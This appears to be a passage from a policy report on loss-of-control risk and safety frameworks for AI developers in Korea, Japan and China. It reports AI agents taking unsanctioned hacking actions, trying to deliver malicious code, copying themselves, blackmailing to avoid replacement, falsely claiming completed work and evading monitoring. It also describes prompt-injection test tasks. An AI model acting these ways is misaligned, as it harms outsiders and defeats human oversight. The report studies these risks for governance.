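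The incident meets only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, but AISI could stop them and ended every run within an hour of the alarm. Before that, nobody had intervened while the behaviour went on between 25 and 28 July, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

Anthropic first responded that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed this and three earlier incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems in the company's models: motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that its plan is acceptable, and a willingness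 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Why capability alone doesn't settle it

AISI then checked whether the behaviour was a one-off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

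| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of this evidence supports Xu. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their recorded reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm to outsiders. A less capable model meets more such obstacles, so it does less damage. But the obstacles matter less as models improve, so the finding should also concern developers that are catching up.

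But the rates don't simply follow capability. Mythos 5.1 came after Mythos 5 and almost never attacked. In a separate analysis of cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. It concluded that training methods had a large influence. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore face quite different risks, so a company's risk can't be inferred from its capability ranking alone.

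The improvement in newer Claude models may also be smaller than it looks, because they more often suspected they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra might act differently in a real system, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident without an internet connection, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every observed run. When the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed a similar gap between answers and actions.

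For the region's companies, this is a serious problem with relying on content tests such as LG's benchmark.

### Behaviour tests of Chinese and Korean models

All eight models in AISI's study came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so its rates can't be applied to Kimi or GLM. Public results for Chinese models are older and more limited.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight models could copy themselves when connected to tools. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did so in five of ten. The researchers had instructed the models to replicate, so the experiment showed that they could do so, not that they were inclined to. Still, more capable models than these already existed at the time.

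In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models were inclined to misbehave. It placed them in a fictional company as email agents, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them. DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 of 100 trials, compared with 96 for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these numbers don't predict how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. However, they suggest that the problem isn't limited to American models.

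The evidence on newer Chinese systems consists mostly of single reports, such as Frontier Security's finding that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment. DeepSeek's reported evaluation of self-replication could be more informative, but the company hasn't published it.

For Korean models, the companies' own codes offer no behaviour tests at all.

The open-weight releases make the lack of Chinese results more worrying. AISI stressed that it tested models without the filters that usually block dangerous behaviour when frontier models are released to the public. But anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can also run it without a filter and connect it to the internet. The model scores higher on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic was selling to the public when AISI ran its test.

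That score doesn't show that Kimi would attack anyone, and the longer lag in cybersecurity suggests that it might fail if it tried. But this isn't enough to support Xu's argument, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are so close to the frontier that anyone who says their systems are "not powerful enough yet" should cite a test result.

### Korean and Japanese developers of smaller models

No comparable estimate of the lag is available for Korean or Japanese models, but the rankings limit how high they could score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all of the top ten places that Huxiu reports, and the lowest score among them is 51, so any Korean or Japanese model on the list scores no higher than 51. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, so an open model from LG, for example, would be at least three months behind on the same index, and possibly much further.

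METR's doubling time gives a horizon of about 2.7 hours with a one-year lag and about 16 minutes with a two-year lag. The second figure deserves little weight because Fithian found that AI systems have about as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one.

Developers of small, limited systems have the best case for leaving loss of control out of their codes. A small model that answers questions in a shopping app, with no tools and no permission to buy anything, lacks the abilities and access that loss of control requires. Korea's law is also lenient toward such developers, since their models probably fall far below its threshold of 10^26 operations.

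Companies can't rely on a model's small size to rule out the risk once the model has tools. In the Fudan study, Qwen2.5-72B could copy itself on request, although it was far smaller than the leading models. A company whose small model controls a payment system should at least check that the model stops when someone withdraws its permission.

Having weak models can also stop being a valid excuse while a company's AI code is still in force. A developer that stays exactly one year behind will reach the July 2026 level in July 2027, and AI codes often last longer than a year. Naver's first framework lasted two years, but it at least had a timetable for reviewing its models as they improved. A similar timetable would suit a developer in this position. The company could publish why it considers its current models too weak, what test it bases that judgement on and when it will test them next.

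### Agents built on another company's model

A company can deploy a capable model without training one. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, ten points above the best Chinese model, and costs about $1.01 per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08. A Korean retailer or Japanese bank can therefore get a stronger agent for less money by buying an American model, and its systems are no longer limited by what its own country's developers can build.

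A rule with a training-compute threshold can miss the software firm that supplies the Seoul trading company's payment agent. If the firm buys access to an outside model and connects it to the trading company's systems, its own training compute is zero, even though its decisions about access made the runaway payments possible. If the outside model is also below the threshold, nobody has a duty under the rule, however much the agent can do.

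One reply is that the model's developer should have the duty. The developer knows how it trained the model, can retrain it, and can fix a fault for every customer at once. Anthropic's diagnosis of the July incident supports this, because no customer could have corrected Mythos 5's motivated reasoning. AISI's researchers also had full access to the models' recorded reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic. A small software firm can't investigate a supplier's model in that way.

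But in July AISI was much like a company deploying someone else's model. It decided to allow internet access, switched off the filters, wrote the faulty prompts and had no live monitoring. It acknowledged that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and the supplier could not have made those choices for it. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers lack of monitoring the common failure in AISI's incident and similar ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Monitoring matters in ordinary use too, because companies increasingly leave agents to carry out long tasks unsupervised. AISI (2026) gives this trend as a reason to study the incident.

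The developer should therefore be responsible for the model's tendencies, and the company that deploys it should be responsible for permissions, monitoring and a working way to stop it. Someone also has to test the model together with these controls, and usually only the deploying company has both.

A service company's AI code should require a new behaviour test whenever the supplier changes the model, not only at launch. In AISI's simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. A company that upgraded from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra could inherit that change without altering its own software.

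## Do written commitments change what companies do?

A clause that requires behaviour tests helps only if the company runs them. Outsiders can't see most of these tests, but they can check whether the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments kept their promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Of the five Korean and Chinese signatories, only Naver published one that METR counts as a framework for severe risks, and Naver has since weakened it.

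### The five signatories

| Company | Signed | What it has published | Does it meet the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | May 2024 | Framework in June 2024, revised in July 2026 | Partly at first, less since the revision |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for on-device AI | No, it has no thresholds and no promise to stop |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | May 2024 | No framework by June 2026 | No |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No framework on METR's list | No |
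| 01.AI | February 2025 | No framework on METR's list | No |

Naver met the deadline almost eight months early, but its text only partly fits the commitments. Its closest equivalent to a threshold for intolerable risk was a sixfold rise in a system's abilities, which led only to an extra review. Its rule against deploying some high-risk systems did fit the commitments, but only for misuse, and Naver removed the rule in its 2026 revision.

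In early 2025 METR listed six signatories that had published no such framework: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. A later version of the list has the same six names. MiniMax and 01.AI had a good reason for missing the deadline, since MLex reported that they joined only days before the Paris summit. Zhipu had nine months, and the Future of Life Institute found that it still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, more than two years after signing. The latest firm evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is METR's count from December 2025, so either could have published one since.

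Eleven of the 15 signatories from other countries had published frameworks by December 2025, compared with one of the five from Korea and China. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, called the absence of most Chinese companies a substantial limitation of the Seoul commitments.

### DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's decision

The most detailed commitment from a large Chinese developer came from DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul text. On 3 December 2026, it published a summary of its risk policy, which lists loss of control as one of four main risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The others are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, according to Liu's *DeepSeek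 Issues AI Risk Policy, with Stricter Review for Open-Sourcing Its Strongest Models* (2026).

DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers in each area of risk:

- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish their weights once they pass a safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. DeepSeek analyses them against its red lines, adds safeguards and needs approval from a new ethics committee.
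- L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek publishes their weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines. If the risk is unacceptable, it doesn't release them.

DeepSeek also promises to test without its website's protective filters every model it plans to publish, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. This puts DeepSeek at level 3 on the four-level scale, up from the narrow level 2 it reached through the 2024 industry pledge.

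One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. A model that counts as L3 today could count as L1 in a year if somebody else had published a stronger one, even though it would be no safer. DeepSeek could prevent this by keeping its red lines fixed, but neither Yicai Global nor Liu reports where DeepSeek drew its red line for loss of control or how it tests for it. Liu also doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

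MiniMax has no known framework but still limited the release of a model. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that the company restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and offers them only to a small number of Chinese research institutions. During its own evaluations and training, MiniMax had found that M4 could break published encryption schemes, escape from a closed test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. The company then strengthened its internal defences.

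The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that has reason to present Chinese companies as responsible. If it is accurate, MiniMax took a costly precaution that no published rule required. With a published framework, outsiders would have known in advance which test result leads to a restriction, and whether the same result would lead MiniMax to restrict M5.

### How researchers score the frameworks

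*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. Naver's 2024 text was among them, but no Chinese company had one to score. The 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. For each criterion, the researchers gave each company a percentage, quoted the relevant passage and suggested an improvement. For having an executive responsible for risk, for example, Anthropic scored 75%, Microsoft 25% and most companies zero.

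Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. They tended to write "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure either.

The supplier of the Seoul trading company's payment agent could state its tolerance as a less than one in 10,000 chance, in any year, that the agent moves more than 100 million won after someone has withdrawn its permission. The supplier would then need two measurable limits. The first might be that the agent uses a password nobody gave it in no more than one of 1,000 test runs. If the agent exceeds that limit, monitoring must catch, for instance, 99% of such attempts before any money moves. If the monitoring can't do that, the supplier stops. These numbers are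 invented, but they are the kind that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found missing.

The researchers also found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards, so even those that name loss of control have mostly not said what they would do about it. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

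The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. They measure whether a promise is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a company could raise its score by adding paragraphs. Another team might also have judged some passages differently.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and covers three Chinese developers but no Korean ones. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows two of those areas and the overall score, out of 4.3.

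| Company | Published framework | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | F | 0.33 |

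The risk assessment grades are the most useful here because the Future of Life Institute bases them on the tests companies carry out rather than on their promises. Every company with a framework got at least a D-, and the rest failed.

The experts relied mainly on public evidence, so they could not distinguish a company that tests in secret from one that doesn't test. DeepSeek's reported evaluation of self-replication would not raise its score. The overall scores also partly reflect written commitments, since one indicator is whether a company signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework to grade, and their marks largely reflect Chinese regulation. The experts chose their own weights within each area and did not all grade every area, so the gap of 0.01 between those two companies is not meaningful. The evidence also predates DeepSeek's new policy.

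xAI's record is a warning against trusting a document by itself. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", going by the company's own survey response. The July 2026 index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework and still scored higher overall.

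### Which comes first, the worry or the text?

Companies with frameworks appear to test more, but the frameworks may not be the reason. A company whose leaders already worry about losing control of AI is more likely both to write the risk down and to test for it.

Imagine 20 developers, ten of them with worried leaders. Nine of the ten worried companies test for loss of control, and so does one of the other ten, whatever their documents contain. Eight of the worried companies and two of the others name the risk in writing. If testing is equally common among those that write and those that don't, the expected numbers that test are:

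- among the ten companies that name the risk: 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 7.4
- among the ten that don't: 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6

In this example, companies that name the risk also test for it almost three times as often as the others, even though writing it down has no effect. The pattern in the Future of Life Institute's grades could arise the same way. Laws may also play a part, since several American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

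Better evidence would come from companies that wrote a framework only because they had to. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish one, whether or not their leaders are worried. If reluctant companies began testing once the law applied to them, while similar companies just outside its scope didn't, worry could not explain the difference. Researchers would still find it hard to separate the effect of the framework from that of the fine, which can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

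Changes within one company over time would also help answer the question. If Naver's records showed that reviews for loss of control began after June 2024 and stopped after July 2026, while its models and safety staff stayed much the same, the text probably mattered. If the reviews never took place, or continued after the revision, it probably didn't. DeepSeek will also have useful records, because its policy requires written records before it publishes an L3 model. If the committee blocked a release that the product team wanted, that would be strong evidence that the policy affects the company's decisions.

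Some evidence so far suggests that written commitments do change what companies do. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the risk that its own models might act against people's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose, so the company had started this work before the policy required it. But Anthropic had written that policy itself, presumably because its leaders were worried about such risks.

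Other evidence supports the worry. In 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Yet Liu reports that it later postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Anthropic thus slowed down after dropping its promise to do so, and MiniMax acted cautiously without a published rule. The evidence suggests that leaders' concern affects conduct more than a written policy does, and that a policy mainly gives staff a reason to do safety work on a schedule.

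### What outsiders can do with a written claim

A written claim can be useful even if it has no effect on the company's staff, because outsiders can check it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

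In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

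This result is more useful than a grade because a reader learns that the conclusion may hold only until the models improve, and which part of the argument Anthropic needs to strengthen.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

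METR had much more access for a second review, of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That criticism was possible only because Anthropic had published a threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous edition from February 2026, was harsher and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

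Preparing for outside review can also reveal incidents a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth in August, in additional transcripts they came across while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Naming the risk had not prevented any of the four incidents.

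The reports also contain awkward admissions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Mowshowitz on the August edition, lists several, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that companies don't usually make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a company's training may just have taught its models to do well on the tests. METR's October review partly supports her view, since even with eight numbered claims, the reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment.

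Her objection applies more strongly to the region's codes. A reviewer could ask Naver for the reviews it promised in 2024, or ask DeepSeek which models it has placed in L3. But the reviewer would find very little to verify in Naver's current promise to "continuously oversee and improve" its AI, or in the Chinese pledge's line about abuse in frontier fields.

Companies in the region have also had less outside scrutiny of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, and its participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, six US companies agreed with the White House on a plan for independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

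### How easily a company can take a promise back

Naver removed the loss-of-control category in its 2026 revision, which is a good reason to doubt that a written category will last. The company didn't need anyone's approval or have to explain the deletion, and the deletion didn't break the Seoul commitments.

The timing makes this worse, because Naver dropped the category while it was giving AI agents more to do in its services, which is when a review for loss of control would have started to matter. If companies can delete a clause once it applies to real products, the clause will mostly bind them before they have anything to test.

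Naver isn't unusual in weakening a promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin publicly criticised Anthropic for changing its pledge and for other decisions. Dario Amodei replied publicly and at length, defending the change as necessary flexibility and listing safety measures that had cost the company money, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

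Stronger enforcement could lead companies to promise less, because they would risk a fine for breaking their own frameworks. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended that document too on grounds of flexibility. A law that sets minimum contents for a framework would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid the fine by leaving out loss of control.

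One argument for written commitments is that the public can see when a company removes them, as Naver did. Kakao never named loss of control, so if its staff stopped testing for it, no document would change. The SaferAI researchers want companies to state their risk tolerance publicly for the same reason, so that outsiders notice when a company relaxes it. They also point out that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a record of its changes and the reasons for them.

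Naver has published no such record. If it briefly explained why it removed loss of control, readers would know whether its reviews had found nothing to worry about or nobody had carried them out.

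## What the safety institutes test and share

Naver hasn't said whether it carried out the reviews it promised in 2024, and Korea's AI Safety Institute can't make it answer. The institutes in Korea, Japan and Singapore write guides, compare methods and test models that companies have released or agreed to share, but they aren't regulators. The Korean and Japanese institutes are both plainer than most companies in the region when they describe AI that evades human control, but their joint tests have mainly covered leaked data, fraud and cyberattacks.

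### Small bodies with few powers

The Korean institute opened in November 2024 as part of ETRI, the research body behind the 2024 expert survey. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models, all after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Korea has no legal procedure for giving the institute a model before release.

Money Today contrasts this with the United States, where five developers take part in government tests before release. At a White House meeting in August, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with closed models that pose serious national security risks. Britain's institute had also received an OpenAI model before release. In the institute's test, the model completed a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts.

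Korea's science ministry replied that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and that Korea had published one of a Kakao model. That is a fair defence of the institute's openness, but the ministry didn't say whether Korea would introduce pre-release testing.

Twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies work with the Cabinet Office to run Japan's AI safety institute, whose secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute reports about 30 staff, including part-timers, compared with roughly 60 at the American institute and 200 at the British one. The government's AI plan of December 2025 called for doubling its staff immediately. The institute says that civil service pay makes recruitment difficult, and that its partners' differing rules on handling information slow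 it down.

Japan AISI's access to models depends on agreements, such as the memorandum it signed with Anthropic in October 2025. It says it still has to build the ability to evaluate models itself. For frontier models, it envisages testing for misuse (悪用) and does not mention loss of control.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and leads much of the region's joint testing. CnAISDA, the Chinese network of institutions, represents China abroad, while bodies such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do the testing. A foreign institute seeking information about a Chinese model may therefore have to approach several organisations, none of which can compel DeepSeek or Alibaba to share anything.

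### The international network

Ten members, not including China, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Korea AISI's 2025 slides list them as Korea, Japan, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, France, Canada, Australia and Kenya.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" and describes the work fairly well. The network began with tracks on synthetic content, system testing and risk assessment for advanced AI, and members have mostly used their joint tests to study testing methods. At a meeting in India in February 2026, the network published a paper on where members agree and still disagree about evaluation. They agree, for example, that an evaluation needs a clear purpose.

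None of the three original tracks was for warning other members about an incident.

### Korea's risk list and its evaluations

On its website, in *AI Safety Assessment*, the Korean institute gives two examples of risks that need managing at the national level. The first is AI that helps someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The second is AI that gets around human oversight by bypassing safety mechanisms, using manipulation and deception, or copying itself "without explicit human consent". This reaches level 2 on the four-level scale. The institute takes both examples from international discussions and doesn't set a threshold for either.

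The institute had hoped to work on such risks with the companies. In January 2025 its head, Kim Myung-joo, announced plans for a risk management system with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. He said even AI companies don't fully understand the dangers hidden in their systems. Whatever came of the plan, it didn't give the three companies a common public list of risks, and Naver dropped loss of control eighteen months after the announcement.

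In December 2025 the ministry published Korea's first evaluation of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks, as MLex reported in *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of those models dated from 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about frontier risk.

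For most of the other models, the institute has published only names and the types of test it ran. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *AI Safety Institute Moves to Publish Model Report Cards*, reports that people in the industry suspect this is because full results would have shown how far government-backed Korean models trail the American ones. Kim said in January 2025 that results would stay confidential, but by June 2026 he was promising to publish as much as possible unless the company refused, though some models will remain anonymous.

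The institute is also moving closer to behaviour tests. When Jeong Hyun-jeong (2026) visited it for *AI Gets a 'Stress Test' Too*, its work covered the autonomous behaviour of agents, cybersecurity and national security. In June 2026 Anthropic and the ministry agreed to pursue adversarial tests of autonomous agents, and the institute signed a separate agreement with OpenAI on evaluation methods for high-risk fields. A published test of a Korean company's agent under the same conditions would be more useful for judging the codes of Naver or Kakao.

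### Japan's guide now covers agents

Japan's institute revised its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2026) on 7 July 2026, mainly because companies had begun to use agents. The guide is for companies that develop or provide AI systems, and has eleven evaluation perspectives.

| Systems covered | Perspectives |
|---|---|
| Language-model systems and agents | Harmful output; false information and manipulation; fairness and inclusion; high-risk and unintended use; privacy; security; explainability |
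| Language-model systems | Robustness; data quality; verifiability |
| Agents | Observation and control |

The "observation and control" perspective covers much of what loss of control involves, though no perspective is titled "loss of control". Observation means monitoring an agent continuously so that people notice when, for example, it acts outside its authority. Control means having a way to stop or correct it. Evaluators check whether they can detect an agent drifting from its user's goal as it runs longer, and whether a person can then step in.

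Japan AISI also explains why an agent might resist. An agent that puts its task first may win a user's trust with persuasive replies, and then use that trust to get around safeguards or gain permissions. An appendix lists more cases:

- An agent evades its filters, permission limits or monitoring, and may become uncontrollable (制御不能).
- It overwrites its permission settings or poses as a user with more authority.
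- It copies itself until people can't control the number of copies.
- It pretends to be obedient while avoiding a safety device.

The institute adds that hostile behaviour can come from an agent's own reasoning as well as from an attacker. The term 制御不能 is therefore less ambiguous here than in the ministries' guidelines.

The guide recommends testing an agent in conditions close to real use to confirm that people can intervene when it takes a high-risk action or behaves abnormally. Because this tests behaviour, the guide reaches level 3. The ministries' advice on agents does not include such a test.

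A company could still run the test badly. If the agent has no reason to continue, pressing stop shows only that the button works, and the guide doesn't ask testers to give the agent a reason. It also doesn't set a pass mark or tell companies to withhold an agent that fails. The guide is voluntary and expects companies mostly to evaluate themselves, with outside evaluators in a supporting role.

The institute's advice on the reasoning text a model writes as it works shows how unsettled the methods are. It suggests checking whether evaluators can obtain this text, but notes that some people think companies shouldn't store it. As a compromise, it proposes encrypting the text and opening it only after something has gone wrong. The text would then help investigators, but too late for anyone to stop the agent.

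### What the joint tests measured

The network's first joint test, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Korea, the UK, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the European Commission ran the third, which tested agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

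The fraud and leakage part had 158 tasks, split equally between the two risks. The institutes wrote or adapted them in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They tested two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller one with open weights. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as one for reading files, so its mistakes could not affect real people.

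The tasks came in three kinds. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In the third, nobody meant any harm, but the agent could easily make a mistake, such as posting a draft message that contained a password. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, so an agent couldn't get a good score by declining everything.

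Two other models then judged each agent's whole record of actions, and human annotators checked their judgments. The share of tasks on which a judge and a human disagreed was also reported as a result. Seah and colleagues treat the exercise chiefly as a study of methods, so its pass rates are a poor basis for ranking models or countries.

These tasks cover misuse, attacks by outsiders and ordinary malfunction. None of them tests whether an agent obeys when a person withdraws its permission. Japanese and Korean testers therefore gained experience in testing agents, but not yet in testing for loss of control.

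Korea and Singapore then ran a more realistic test together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks. One agent handled refunds, for instance, and another booked flights and paid for them in a browser. Another language model played the users, who had no bad intentions.

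Both institutes tested the same scenarios, but each built its own version of the environment to see whether that changed the findings. Most tools ran on local copies of real software filled with invented data, but the Slack tool used a real workspace where people could read the agent's messages. The agents could also see many irrelevant files, as they would in an ordinary office.

The researchers wrote 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no criteria for each task. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". The judge checked what the agent had put in the email, regardless of what the agent later said about it.

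Safety was hard to score because an incompetent agent can look safe. Suppose a refund task has ten safety criteria. A capable agent finishes the task and meets eight of them, scoring 80%. Another gives up early, so only two criteria apply, and it scores 100% by meeting both. Baek and colleagues therefore also recorded how often a criterion did not apply.

None of the three agents handled every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents often completed a task but looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person. Some also claimed to have done things they hadn't, and some showed signs of recognising that they were in a simulation.

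False claims matter most for loss of control. If the Seoul office agent reported that it had stopped paying suppliers when it hadn't, the accountant might not check. The researchers' fifth category of risk, an agent going beyond the proper limits of its task, is also relevant. The two institutes could test for loss of control directly by having the simulated user in the flight-booking scenario cancel the agent's permission just before it pays.

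Singapore's other recent work has a similar emphasis. Its institute says participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for data leaks in Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge. Singapore has also published a companion to the Singapore Consensus that covers managing the risks of agents, which could widen the scope of later joint tests.

### A shopping agent that keeps buying

Suppose a Korean retailer builds a shopping agent on an open-weight model. A customer lets it spend 50,000 won a week on groceries. The agent finds a second card in her account and spends 900,000 won. When she withdraws its permission, it tells her it has stopped but continues through another account it opened. The retailer's engineers take six hours to shut it down. A supermarket in Osaka and a delivery service in Shanghai run agents on the same model.

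In Korea, the retailer probably doesn't have to report this under the AI Basic Act, unless the model is powerful enough to fall under Article 32. Other laws could have applied if the agent had leaked the customer's data, but it only spent her money.

The retailer could voluntarily tell the Korean institute, which would recognise the problem because its own list includes AI that gets around human oversight. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* also describes plans for a safety information system, which might eventually take such reports. But the retailer's staff would first have to see the event as more than a refund, and whether they do depends on the list they work from.

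| Document | Where the incident would probably go |
|---|---|
| Naver, version 2.0 | Harm to users' economic value |
| LG, K-AUT | Seizure of Agent Authority |
| Kakao, risk framework | Technical risk |
| KT, technical report | No category, because the agent produced no harmful content |
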